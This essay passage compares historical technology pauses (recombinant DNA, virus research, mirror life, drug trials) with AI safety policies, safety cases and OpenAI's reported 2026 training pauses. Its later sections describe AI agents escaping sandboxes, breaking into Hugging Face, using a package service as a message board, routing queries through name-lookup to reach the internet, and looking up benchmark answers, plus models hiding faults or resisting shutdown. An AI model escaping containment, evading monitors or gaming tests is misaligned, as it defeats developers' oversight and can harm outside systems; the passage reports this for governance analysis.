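Staged programmes for interstellar probes exist only on paper, but biologists have several times stopped their own experiments because they feared an outbreak, and regulators require staged trials for nearly every new medicine. These cases are evidence about whether people can keep to a delay and whether they end it for good reasons.

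### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer from person to person, and Berg postponed the experiment.

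In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to stop giving bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not naturally have, and to stop putting DNA from animal viruses into them. The moratorium would last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or had found adequate ways to keep the new molecules from spreading. Although no law enforced it, no one is known to have broken it.

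The moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted about seven months. In February 1975, some 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They had hardly any data on the size of the risk, so they agreed to match the containment to their best guess of it. An experiment that seemed harmless needed only ordinary laboratory practice. A riskier one needed a sealed room, or bacteria so weakened that they would die outside the laboratory. The most dangerous experiments remained off limits.

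The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this scheme into detailed guidelines in June 1976. Researchers then tested whether the feared disaster could happen. Specialists in infectious disease concluded in 1977 that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. In one test, bacteria carrying DNA from a mouse tumour virus were far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. The NIH began relaxing its rules in 1979, and within a few years most experiments needed no special approval. In 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by altered bacteria. Nobody has traced an epidemic to the kinds of experiment named in the letter.

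This is probably the best example of a conditional delay that people imposed, kept and ended. But they restarted the work before anyone had shown that the risk was low, because they had met the second half of the release condition, a way to contain the danger. The reassuring evidence came later. That order was reasonable because a weakened bacterium that escaped would probably die, but it would be reckless for a technology whose first escape could end humanity's future.

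The moratorium also restrained only people who shared the worry. The organisers left biological weapons off the agenda at Asilomar. At the time, the Soviet Union was secretly building a biological weapons programme that used the same methods, although it had signed the treaty banning such weapons.

### The American pause on virus-enhancing research

In 2011, researchers in the Netherlands and Wisconsin altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They wanted to learn whether H5N1 might cause a human pandemic. Critics feared that the altered virus would start one if it escaped or was stolen. Flu researchers voluntarily paused this work for about a year.

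In October 2014 the American government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. It did so after several safety lapses at its own laboratories, including the discovery of forgotten vials of smallpox. The pause affected about twenty projects, and the NIH later let roughly half of them continue.

Officials planned to lift the pause once they had assessed the risks and benefits and adopted a policy for reviewing such work. These conditions were procedural, so the government could meet them while experts still disagreed about how dangerous the research was. The epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated in 2014 that each year of such work in one laboratory had a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of starting a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, who led the Dutch experiments, replied that his laboratory would start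 one less than once in 33 billion years. Even Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower figure is more than three million times Fouchier's.

In December 2017 the government lifted the pause and instead had a panel of officials review projects before they were funded, to judge whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method existed. The panel reviewed only a handful of projects in the following years, partly because it depended on the funding agency to refer them. A broader policy was due to take effect in May 2025, but that month a presidential order scrapped it and again suspended the most dangerous federally funded work until officials had written stricter rules.

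The first pause held, but it covered only research funded by the American government. It also ended without settling the dispute behind it, which helps explain why a second suspension followed less than eight years later. When writing a policy is enough to end a pause, the condition is easy to meet, and meeting it gives little evidence about the danger.

### Mirror life

Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of hands, but life on Earth consistently uses one form of each. A mirror organism would use only the opposite forms. None exists, and none can evolve from existing life, but scientists might eventually build one. In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and 36 colleagues published *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life* in *Science*. Some of them had hoped to build a mirror organism, and most had been sceptical of the danger at first. They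 warned that immune systems might fail to stop mirror bacteria, and that most of the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check could not attack them. They could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

Adamala and colleagues recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless "compelling evidence emerges that mirror life would not pose extraordinary dangers". This is almost exactly the kind of conditional delay proposed here, with the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. It is stricter than Asilomar's because containment is not enough to end it. It rules out even organisms designed to die outside the laboratory, since safeguards can fail and other people could copy the method without them.

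The proposed delay would begin well before anyone created a mirror organism. It would also prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, but would put no new limits on most work with individual mirror molecules. Those molecules are useful because the body breaks them down slowly. The Institut Pasteur, which hosted a conference on mirror life in Paris in June 2025, notes that two drugs made largely of mirror amino acids are already on sale, and that chemists can make such drugs without any mirror organism.

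Scientists and official bodies have mostly endorsed the warning. *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025) reports that Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety examined the analysis in 2025 and supported its main findings. The experts in Paris agreed that mirror life should not be created and that funders should refuse to pay for it. The US National Academies and the University of Manchester have also held meetings or talks on the risks, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. The World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) found few foreseeable benefits and considered catastrophic harm plausible. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Mirror Life* (March 2026) proposes a global forum to define "red lines" long before anyone can build a mirror organism. There may be some time to do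 this, since *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the technology was 10 to 30 years away as of November.

These conclusions are only advice, and scientists still disagree about where the red lines belong. Much of the debate is about the mirror version of the ribosome, the structure that assembles a cell's proteins. Some researchers want to build one to make useful molecules, while others think it would bring mirror life closer for little benefit. In BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026), Sebastian Oehm, who signed the 2024 warning, argues against drawing a line just before the final bad outcome, because even a small violation would put the world at risk.

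The biochemist David Perrin doubts the danger. He told BBC Science Focus that short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, and that several common antibiotics should work on mirror cells. But the World Health Organization expects only a few existing antibiotics to work and sees no way to protect every threatened species.

People can investigate this disagreement without building the organism. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, offers grants to study how immune systems and antibiotics act on mirror molecules. The Institut Pasteur suggests putting ordinary bacteria in a mirror-image chemical environment, which would reproduce the mismatch safely. The results could weaken or strengthen the case for delay. It is less clear what would count as "compelling". An organism that spared humans might still destroy crops, and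 nobody has specified how many species researchers would have to check.

Restraint has also meant giving up little money so far. The Congressional Research Service (2025), which advises American lawmakers, found two federal grants for mirror life, both from 2019 and worth nearly $4 million together. That is less than 1 percent of the $500 million to $1 billion that Cuéllar and his co-authors think might speed up its creation. Nobody is known to be working on it now, and hardly anyone would profit from it. But research on mirror molecules and ordinary synthetic cells is bringing the necessary methods closer, and the UN advisers expect lower costs to let more people try. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* recommends working openly with China, because secrecy or an alliance that excluded it could provoke the competition everyone should avoid.

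### Clinical trials as staged adoption

Medicine has the most developed example of staged adoption. After laboratory and animal tests, a company usually gives a new drug to larger and larger groups of people, and a review before each phase can stop the testing. The last column of the table shows how common a side effect must be to have a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once in the largest group listed.

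| Phase | People who take part | What researchers mainly learn | Side effect likely to appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100, often healthy volunteers | Which doses people tolerate | 1 in 33 |
| 2 | Up to a few hundred patients | Whether the drug seems to work, and its common side effects | 1 in 100, with 300 patients |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | Whether it works better than a placebo or the usual treatment | 1 in 1,000 |
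| 4, after approval | Many thousands | Rare and long-term effects | 1 in 10,000, with 30,000 patients |

The last column uses the same formula as the unilateralist's curse, with $p$ as the share of people a side effect affects and $n$ as the number who take the drug. The chance of at least one case reaches 95 percent when $p$ is about $3/n$. The figures are optimistic because in many trials half of the participants don't receive the drug.

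These reviews do stop drugs. By the American regulator's rough figures, about 70 percent of drugs pass the first phase, a third of those pass the second, and a little over a quarter of those that remain pass the third, so about 6 percent pass all three.

Step-by-step introduction also matters within a single trial phase. In London in 2006, six volunteers received an experimental antibody called TGN1412 in quick succession, and all six suffered organ failure. They survived, but waiting to see how the first person reacted would have spared the other five. European regulators later advised researchers to leave time between the first doses of risky new drugs.

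Even a large trial can miss a serious harm if the drug causes an illness that is already common. The painkiller Vioxx reached the American market in 1999 and raised the risk of heart attacks, which many of its users were already likely to have. The manufacturer withdrew it in 2004. A study led by David Graham, an official at the American drug regulator, estimated that the drug had by then caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

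The manufacturer could at least stop selling Vioxx, and people who had never taken it were unharmed. Drug trials rely on being able to withdraw a drug and on harm being limited to the people who take it. A radical technology could expose everyone on Earth at the first step, so the steps would have to increase something other than the number of people exposed, such as how capable a system is or what it can reach. Each step would also have to show what to expect from the next. Drug developers face a milder version of this problem when they move from animals to humans, as with the antibody in the London trial, which had seemed safe in monkeys.

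### Maas's survey

Four cases are a small sample, and the people who cite them usually choose ones that suit their argument. Matthijs Maas, who studies the law and governance of AI, has compiled a working list of about 160 candidate cases of technological delay, restraint or abandonment. Maas said many of them needed further study.

*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) sorts a selection of historical cases into two broad groups, one of which consists of technologies that arrived late. Weavers had worked for some five thousand years before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733, apparently because nobody had seen the opportunity. English investors avoided mechanical sawmills for centuries because they mistakenly believed Parliament had outlawed them, and Japan's rulers restricted firearms for about 250 years. Rivalry between officials delayed India's nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union's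 first long-range missiles.

In the other group of cases, people considered a technology and gave it up. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned weapons designed to scatter radioactive dust. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. Countries began or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes, and most ended without producing a bomb.

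The recurring causes of restraint are mostly mundane. Decision-makers thought that a project would fail or cost too much, or that they already had something as good. In other cases a government fell, agencies fought over money, or diplomats gave up the project as part of a deal. Maas finds only a few cases in which people held back because of moral concern, treaty commitments or fear of the risks. These cases are the closest to conditional delay, whereas a country that abandons a weapon because it looks useless might return to it when the design improves.

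Some entries may not be cases of restraint. Maas attributes the decline of the early electric car partly to drivers who found petrol engines more masculine, but batteries also stored far less energy than a tank of petrol, which alone could explain the decline. The count of 160 will therefore probably shrink on closer study.

The count of known cases of restraint could also be too low. Maas points out that people remember the weapons that spread and the treaties that failed, but pay little attention to technologies that nobody built. Historians may also assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked. But a longer list still wouldn't give a success rate, because it leaves out failed attempts at restraint. Some of those are also hard to find, as the Soviet weapons programme was while it remained secret.

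The research group AI Impacts has looked for cases in which the temptation to proceed was strong. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, draws on three: nuclear power, geoengineering to cool the planet, and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* values forgone geoengineering at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. Any single country has a much smaller incentive, because it would pay the costs and take the blame while the whole world shared the benefit. A company that expected to own the first superintelligence would have a far more direct reason to continue.

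### What caution has cost

Two of these examples, nuclear power and medicine, also show how much harm a delay can do. In medicine, a 1992 American law let the drug regulator charge companies fees and hire more staff, which shortened its reviews. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that quicker access to drugs saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Drugs that the regulator approved under the new system and later withdrew as unsafe led to the loss of at most about 56,000 years. Even on the least favourable figures, patients gained two and a half times as many years as they lost.

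The study compares fast and slow reviews of finished trials, so it does not show that companies could safely skip a phase. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated how large a chance of approving a useless drug regulators should tolerate, and their analysis suggests that the right amount of caution depends on the patient. The usual limit is 2.5 percent. They would raise it to about 25 percent for advanced pancreatic cancer, which kills nearly everyone who has it, and lower it slightly for prostate cancer. Bostrom's timing model similarly implies that people with little time left should accept a riskier launch.

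Safety rules delayed nuclear power in the United States, and nobody had said what evidence of safety would allow those rules to be loosened. In 1973 American officials expected reactors to supply more than half of the country's electricity by 2000, but the actual share was about a fifth. No company started building a new American reactor between 1978 and 2013, partly because the accumulated safety rules had made new plants too expensive, and partly because fossil fuels were cheap and demand was weaker.

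The climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution since 1971 by replacing fossil fuels. Reactors that were never built would have prevented more, because power stations burned coal instead. When Germany began closing its reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident, fossil fuels replaced much of their output. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in a 2019 paper that the dirtier air caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year.

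After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Japan shut down its reactors, electricity became more expensive, and people heated their homes less. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi studied cities with little more than a quarter of Japan's population and attributed at least 1,280 deaths there between 2011 and 2014 to the higher prices. They compared this with a projection of about 130 eventual deaths from the accident's radiation.

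All these numbers come from models of what would have happened otherwise, and the nuclear ones also depend on estimates of how many deaths a given amount of pollution causes. They are still good evidence that too much caution can kill more people than the hazard it guards against. Yudkowsky and Soares, who want to stop superintelligence, accept this. They argue in *Can a technology really be stopped?*, on their book's website, that American drug rules kill more people than they save and that regulation essentially destroyed the country's nuclear industry. They conclude that humanity can clearly hold back a technology but has too often held back the wrong ones.

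Conditional delay would not apply to medicines or reactors, because neither is a radical technology. But they show that a delay may last too long without anyone noticing. A regulator who approves a deadly drug will face the victims' families, whereas patients who die waiting for a good drug seldom learn that it could have saved them. The people in charge of a delay should therefore have to publish what is lost by waiting and justify each extension.

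### Why the successes may not repeat

Restraint was easier in some of these cases than in others, and the table adds the best-known failure for comparison.

| Case | Reason to go ahead | Who had to hold back | What people could use instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Scientific discovery; commercial value still uncertain | A small research community | Other experiments, for a few months |
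| Virus-enhancing research | Knowledge about pandemics | About twenty projects with American funding | Safer ways to study the same viruses |
| Mirror life | Curiosity and a few speculative uses | Nobody known to be building it | Chemically made mirror molecules |
| New medicines | Large profits and patients' lives | Every company, by law | Existing treatments, if any |
| Nuclear weapons after 1945 | Military power | The United States and the Soviet Union | Nothing comparable |

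In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under an international agency. America would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted disarmament first. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites Boudreaux and colleagues' lesson for AI that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. Rivals could refuse a delay for the same reason if it let the leading country keep its most advanced systems while others stopped.

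The decisions of many countries to give up nuclear weapons programmes later on are more encouraging, since these countries had strong military reasons to continue. But several were under American protection, which substituted for a bomb of their own. Medicine is the one case in the table where restraint has held for decades despite the prospect of large profits. Governments could enforce the rules through courts and inspectors, and a company that completed the trials could sell its drug.

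Maas warns against optimism about AI. Past restraint was easier when a technology needed many years of work before it made money, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. By contrast, several companies compete to develop AI, and they sell each intermediate version. Mirror life fits these conditions much better, which is probably why its opponents have met little resistance.

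The DNA moratorium lasted months and the virus pause three years, so they are useful precedents for a short pause before launching superintelligence. They offer little support for the 39-year wait in the simplest timing model, and even less for a thousand years of reflection. Japan restricted firearms for longer, but that restriction depended on a government that had also closed most of the country to foreigners.

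None of these technologies could deliberately resist being withdrawn. A drug company can recall a drug, and a government can close a reactor. An escaped virus or mirror bacterium might be impossible to recall, but it would not anticipate the attempt. A superintelligence that wanted to keep running might hide its faults during a review, copy itself elsewhere or persuade its owners to leave it on. This possibility makes it even more important to follow Oehm's advice about mirror life and draw the line early enough that the people enforcing it can make a mistake and still recover.

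## Tests of AI systems and pauses in their development

AI companies already try to detect when a model is becoming too dangerous to develop further. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, stopped training its strongest models twice in 2026, and those pauses are the closest AI development has come to a conditional delay. The tests behind such decisions are fairly good at finding dangerous models but much worse at showing that a model is safe, and none could yet show that the risk from a superintelligence is low.

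### Company policies as staged adoption

The leading AI companies have safety policies that work in steps. A company lists the abilities that worry it, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for each. It then tests its models, and a model that reaches a threshold needs particular safeguards before the company can continue. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that the policies also set conditions for halting development if the safeguards are inadequate. The steps are based mainly on what the model can do, unlike the phases of a drug trial, which expose more and more people.

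The highest threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is "Critical". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model is Critical in hacking if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a goal. Such a model needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. These safeguards must stop malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself.

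The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a review of the safety case before the company releases a model that has reached a critical capability level. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, the review also covers large-scale internal use.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised in 2023 to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. The February 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy weakened that promise. The new version separates what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, on the grounds that stopping alone may achieve little. This is the argument that somebody else will go ahead anyway, and a company competing to develop AI is badly placed to judge it.

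OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into three stages, with a safety review before each move to the next. The table is based on a summary by the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞 (Nihon Jiji Shimbun, 2026).

| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and testing in an isolated environment | Isolation and monitoring |
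| Internal use | Staff use it for real work, with access to the internet, company messages and source code | The model's own alignment, automatic filters, monitoring |
| Public release | Individuals and organisations use it widely | Alignment, filters, investigation of misuse afterwards |

"Alignment" here means that the model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI believes the danger changes greatly at the second stage, because the model can then directly affect the systems the company uses to build AI. The first irreversible step could therefore come before the public has seen the model.

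A developer can meet these requirements without showing that a risk is low. In September 2026, OpenAI judged that the safeguards on its new model Astra "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", but it did not give a probability of such harm for outsiders to compare with a limit set in advance.

### What a safety case contains

A safety case makes this kind of judgement easier to check, because it sets out the reasoning behind it. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the assumptions behind a safety case for training an AI agent to search the web. In simplified form, the case would look like this:

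- Claim: the agent can practise searching without affecting anything outside OpenAI.
- Argument: it cannot reach the live internet, and monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.
- Evidence: the network sends the agent's requests to a stored copy of the web, filters block other traffic, and monitors check what the agent does.

On 20 September 2026, the agent reached the live internet and the monitors detected it. Because OpenAI had written the argument down, it could see which half was wrong and which was right.

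*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument that a developer could use. The simplest is that the system is incapable of causing a catastrophe, which suits weak models but is useless for a superintelligence. The second is that control measures would stop the system from doing harm even if it tried, as in the example. The third is that the system could cause a catastrophe but can be trusted not to. The fourth relies on the judgement of credible AI advisers, but somebody would first need a good reason to trust them.

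So far, companies have relied mainly on the first two. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed in September 2026 requiring structured safety documents before any frontier training run continues. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each new level of capability.

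### OpenAI's two pauses

The first pause followed an attack by OpenAI's models. In July 2026 the company was testing how well the models could hack, with safeguards reduced to show their full ability. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around the controls that isolated them and broke into part of the company's research infrastructure. They also broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had told them to attack it. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, reports that thousands of agents found a way out and hundreds took part in the attack. The agents had used an internal service for software packages as a message board and to reach the internet.

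On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped running its frontier models on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It had also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI slowed work on another model, Astra, because it had found that Astra might be at the Critical level for hacking. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading laboratory slowing work on a model because of its hacking ability.

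OpenAI isolated its training environments more strictly and redesigned the network so that no single breach would open a route to the internet. It also extended its monitoring with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every fragment of text it produces and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough checks. The monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. If staff could not rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes, they were expected to pause the run. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

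Twenty-three days later, another agent reached the outside internet. Its task was to identify a person from clues in a blog post, using only the stored copy of the web. When the search tool returned irrelevant results, the agent tried other search engines directly, but those requests failed. It could still use the service that translates website names into numerical addresses, and it found a way to send questions through that service to a public chatbot. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours.

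OpenAI stopped that run and decided never to resume training the model involved. It then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and done more "red-teaming", in which testers try to break the defences. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that OpenAI told its own agents to escape from their environments, and that they found more previously unknown weaknesses.

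Work resumed on 1 October. Two independent layers now block the route the agent used, and all frontier reinforcement learning uses stored web pages. A central switch can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds, even if the researcher's own program includes no way to stop. The requirements for authorising new training now include continuous attacks on the defences.

OpenAI announced both pauses as its own decisions and did not name the people who made them. Its internal Safety Advisory Group may review decisions at each stage, and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

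### The pauses as conditional delays

The September pause fits the definition of a conditional delay quite well. During the pause, OpenAI published what finding would end it, and the search for that finding uncovered other flaws. The company also stopped far more than the failed run, even though stopping was expensive and its rivals could carry on. At least one AI company, then, has been willing to pause voluntarily.

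The condition covered only a leak in the network and gave little reason to think that the next agent would stop looking for leaks. The Asilomar biologists also relied on containment when they restarted their work, but their weakened bacteria did not look for ways to escape. OpenAI had already strengthened and red-teamed its research environments during the first pause without finding the gap that the September agent used, so passing the same kind of check in October is weak evidence that no gap remains.

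OpenAI also wrote the condition and decided when it was met. Outsiders have had some role. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published their own investigations of the July attack, and in November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR and three other organisations would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that the assessors' access looked much more restricted than the "employee level" that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

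Employees who might object also need protection. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the company's oversight bodies that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. One of the three had been METR's technical contact for the investigation of the July attack. OpenAI said it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns. Whoever is right, a release condition is less credible if the staff who know most about the evidence fear for their jobs.

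Both pauses were also short. OpenAI's September pause lasted eleven days, which may be enough to repair a network, but nobody has suggested that it is enough to learn how to make a superintelligence trustworthy. The shortest pause in Bostrom's scenario with several phases of safety work lasts 3.6 months, about ten times as long.

### How many trials it would take

A developer may want to show by testing that a system can be trusted. The rule for rare side effects in drug trials applies here too. If the system passes $n$ independent trials without a failure, the developer can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is no higher than about $3/n$. For a hundred trials, that limit is about 3 percent. Lowering it to one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million with a single failure.

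OpenAI's tests of Astra show that a model can do very well on a test without the test establishing that its failure rate is low. After the July attack, the company built "honeypot" tests, in which a model could try to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard hacking task. The older model GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56 percent of the simulated tests. Astra never did, which is a large improvement. But even zero attempts in 1,000 tests would be compatible with a failure rate of 0.3 percent, or 3,000 attempts per million tasks.

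A developer needs far more trials when one failure is enough to end humanity's future. If people will use a system $N$ times, and each use has probability $p$ of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is roughly $Np$. To show by trials alone that this risk is below 1 percent, the developer needs $3N/n<0.01$, where $n$ is the number of trials run without a failure. That requires about $300N$ trials, or 300 for each time people will use the system.

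Computers can run millions of trials, but it is harder to make each trial independent and similar to real use, as the formula also requires. A million versions of the same honeypot might amount to only a few independent trials, because a model that recognises one as a trap will probably recognise the rest. During the September incident, the agent worked out that its question might come from BrowseComp, a well-known benchmark, and searched the benchmark's files for the answer. More generally, a model may behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested, which Bostrom's testing model does not account for.

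The $3/n$ bound is based only on trial results and leaves out any other knowledge of the system, which could favour the developer. Engineers do not drive three million lorries over a bridge before opening it, because they understand what holds it up. The same kind of understanding let physicists judge that colliders were safe, and an AI developer who had it would need far fewer trials.

### Why weaker systems are a poor guide

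Nobody can test a superintelligence before it exists, so tests have to use weaker systems. The results apply to a superintelligence only if it is similar to those systems in the respects that matter.

AI models can gain abilities suddenly. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* gives the example of in-context learning, which is learning a task from examples in the model's instructions. This ability fully emerged as computing power increased fivefold. The assessment concluded that an increase of threefold or even less might change how dangerous a model is. Anthropic's original policy called for new tests after each fourfold increase in effective computing power, and OpenAI's after each twofold increase. The shorter interval is therefore safer, but it costs more and still leaves a gap between tests.

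A weak system may also behave well because it has no better option. If a model cannot find a flaw in its sandbox, a test does not show what it would do if it found one. Many copies of a model working together may also do more than one copy can. OpenAI gives this as one reason for strict controls on research, where it has used 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. Testing agents one at a time would not have revealed the message board that they built in July.

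Trials on one AI model are decent evidence about the next model if it is slightly stronger, but poor evidence about a superintelligence, which might understand the tests better than the people who designed them.

### Measuring ability and looking inside

A threshold is useful only if somebody can tell when a model has reached it, and that is becoming harder. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it can complete half the time, based on how long those tasks take skilled people. According to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, and leading models could already do many of them. If a model completes nearly all the tasks in a test, the result shows only that its ability is above the range the test can measure.

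METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, from November 2026, reports horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. At that rate, by late 2027 METR would need tasks that take a skilled person nearly seven working weeks, and would have to pay people to do them for comparison. Much important work, such as choosing a good research direction, also has no answer that a computer can check.

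If a safety review of an AI company's model takes four months, the company may have a model with twice the time horizon by the time the review ends. Unless the company waits for the review before developing further, the review may describe a system the company has already surpassed.

Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, could provide understanding that trials do not. If researchers could read a system's aims from its internal activity, they would not have to infer them from millions of examples of good behaviour. Anthropic's interpretability team set out to explain neural networks completely, but its *Interpretability team priorities update*, by Jack Lindsey, reported in December 2026 that this had proved difficult. The team moved to work that could improve safety within 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text is going better,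 and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

Such monitors can strengthen a control argument today, since even an unreliable detector may catch what a network filter misses. But they cannot support the argument that a superintelligence is trustworthy, because that would require confidence that they had missed nothing important in a system more complicated than any they had been tested on.

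Developers also monitor the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. This helps as long as models write down that they intend to cheat, as some do. But the dismissed OpenAI researchers report that models of Astra's class became harder to monitor this way. A source of evidence can therefore get worse as the systems improve, whereas the timing models assume that safety research only ever makes progress.

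### Learning from gradual deployment

The best argument against waiting for better tests is that some evidence comes only from use. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, observes that no testers, however skilled, can uncover a model's full abilities and risks as well as internet users will after release. Millions of people try things the developers never thought of. After release, investigators can also search for misuse across many accounts, which no laboratory test can imitate. On this view, a company that withheld its models until it understood them would learn less about them, and the eventual release would be a larger jump in capability.

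OpenAI's experience partly supports this. The company learned from the July attack that isolation alone does not contain a capable model, and it now monitors all its research runs of frontier models. Years of theoretical work on containment had not produced that warning about the package service. OpenAI also released Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers first, and plans to widen access for defenders later.

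But the two escapes happened during research, before anyone outside the company could use the models. Gradual release does not make research proceed in small steps. It also works only if people survive the mistakes and have time to learn from them. At the pace METR reports, a company that needs a year to understand one model will by then have models with ten times the time horizon. This is a reason to wait longer between steps, so the argument for learning by deployment can support delay.

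Smaller steps do not automatically reduce the total danger. If each of ten steps has a 1 percent chance of producing a system that is dangerous in a way that was not apparent in earlier systems, the total chance is nearly 10 percent. Dividing each step in two reduces that total only if it more than halves the chance at each step. That seems likely when danger grows smoothly and people can correct problems as they appear, but much less likely when the danger comes from a single change, such as a model becoming able to prevent its own shutdown.

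In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that all leading developers adopt a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and show at each one that their safeguards are adequate before going further. This would extend staged adoption to a whole industry and relieve each company of the fear that a pause only helps its rivals. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) explains that the first check would be whether people can monitor the model well enough. One suggested way to locate the limits is "perplexity", a measure of how well a model predicts text, but this could only indicate when a check is due. OpenAI has not yet specified where the first limit lies or what evidence would let a developer pass it.

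## What experts, the public and legislators would require before superintelligence is built

OpenAI's proposed limits would apply only to developers that agreed to them. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would apply to everyone. It would lift the prohibition only once there is broad scientific consensus that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Surveys and polls give some idea of how far both conditions are from being met. American and British legislators have since proposed laws, but most of these set quite different conditions, or none.

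### The Statement and its critics

The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. According to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), the signatories included Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, the political strategist Steve Bannon, and Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI. More than 71,000 people have signed, about 5,000 of them through a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The list shows that the concern crosses political lines, but it can't show a consensus because it doesn't record how many people disagreed.

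The Statement requires agreement that superintelligence *will* be built safely, not just that it *can* be. People often confuse the two. In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), one speaker described a similar call as asking for consensus on how superintelligence "can be done safely". A method that works in principle would satisfy that version, but the Statement's wording also requires confidence that whoever builds the system will use the method properly.

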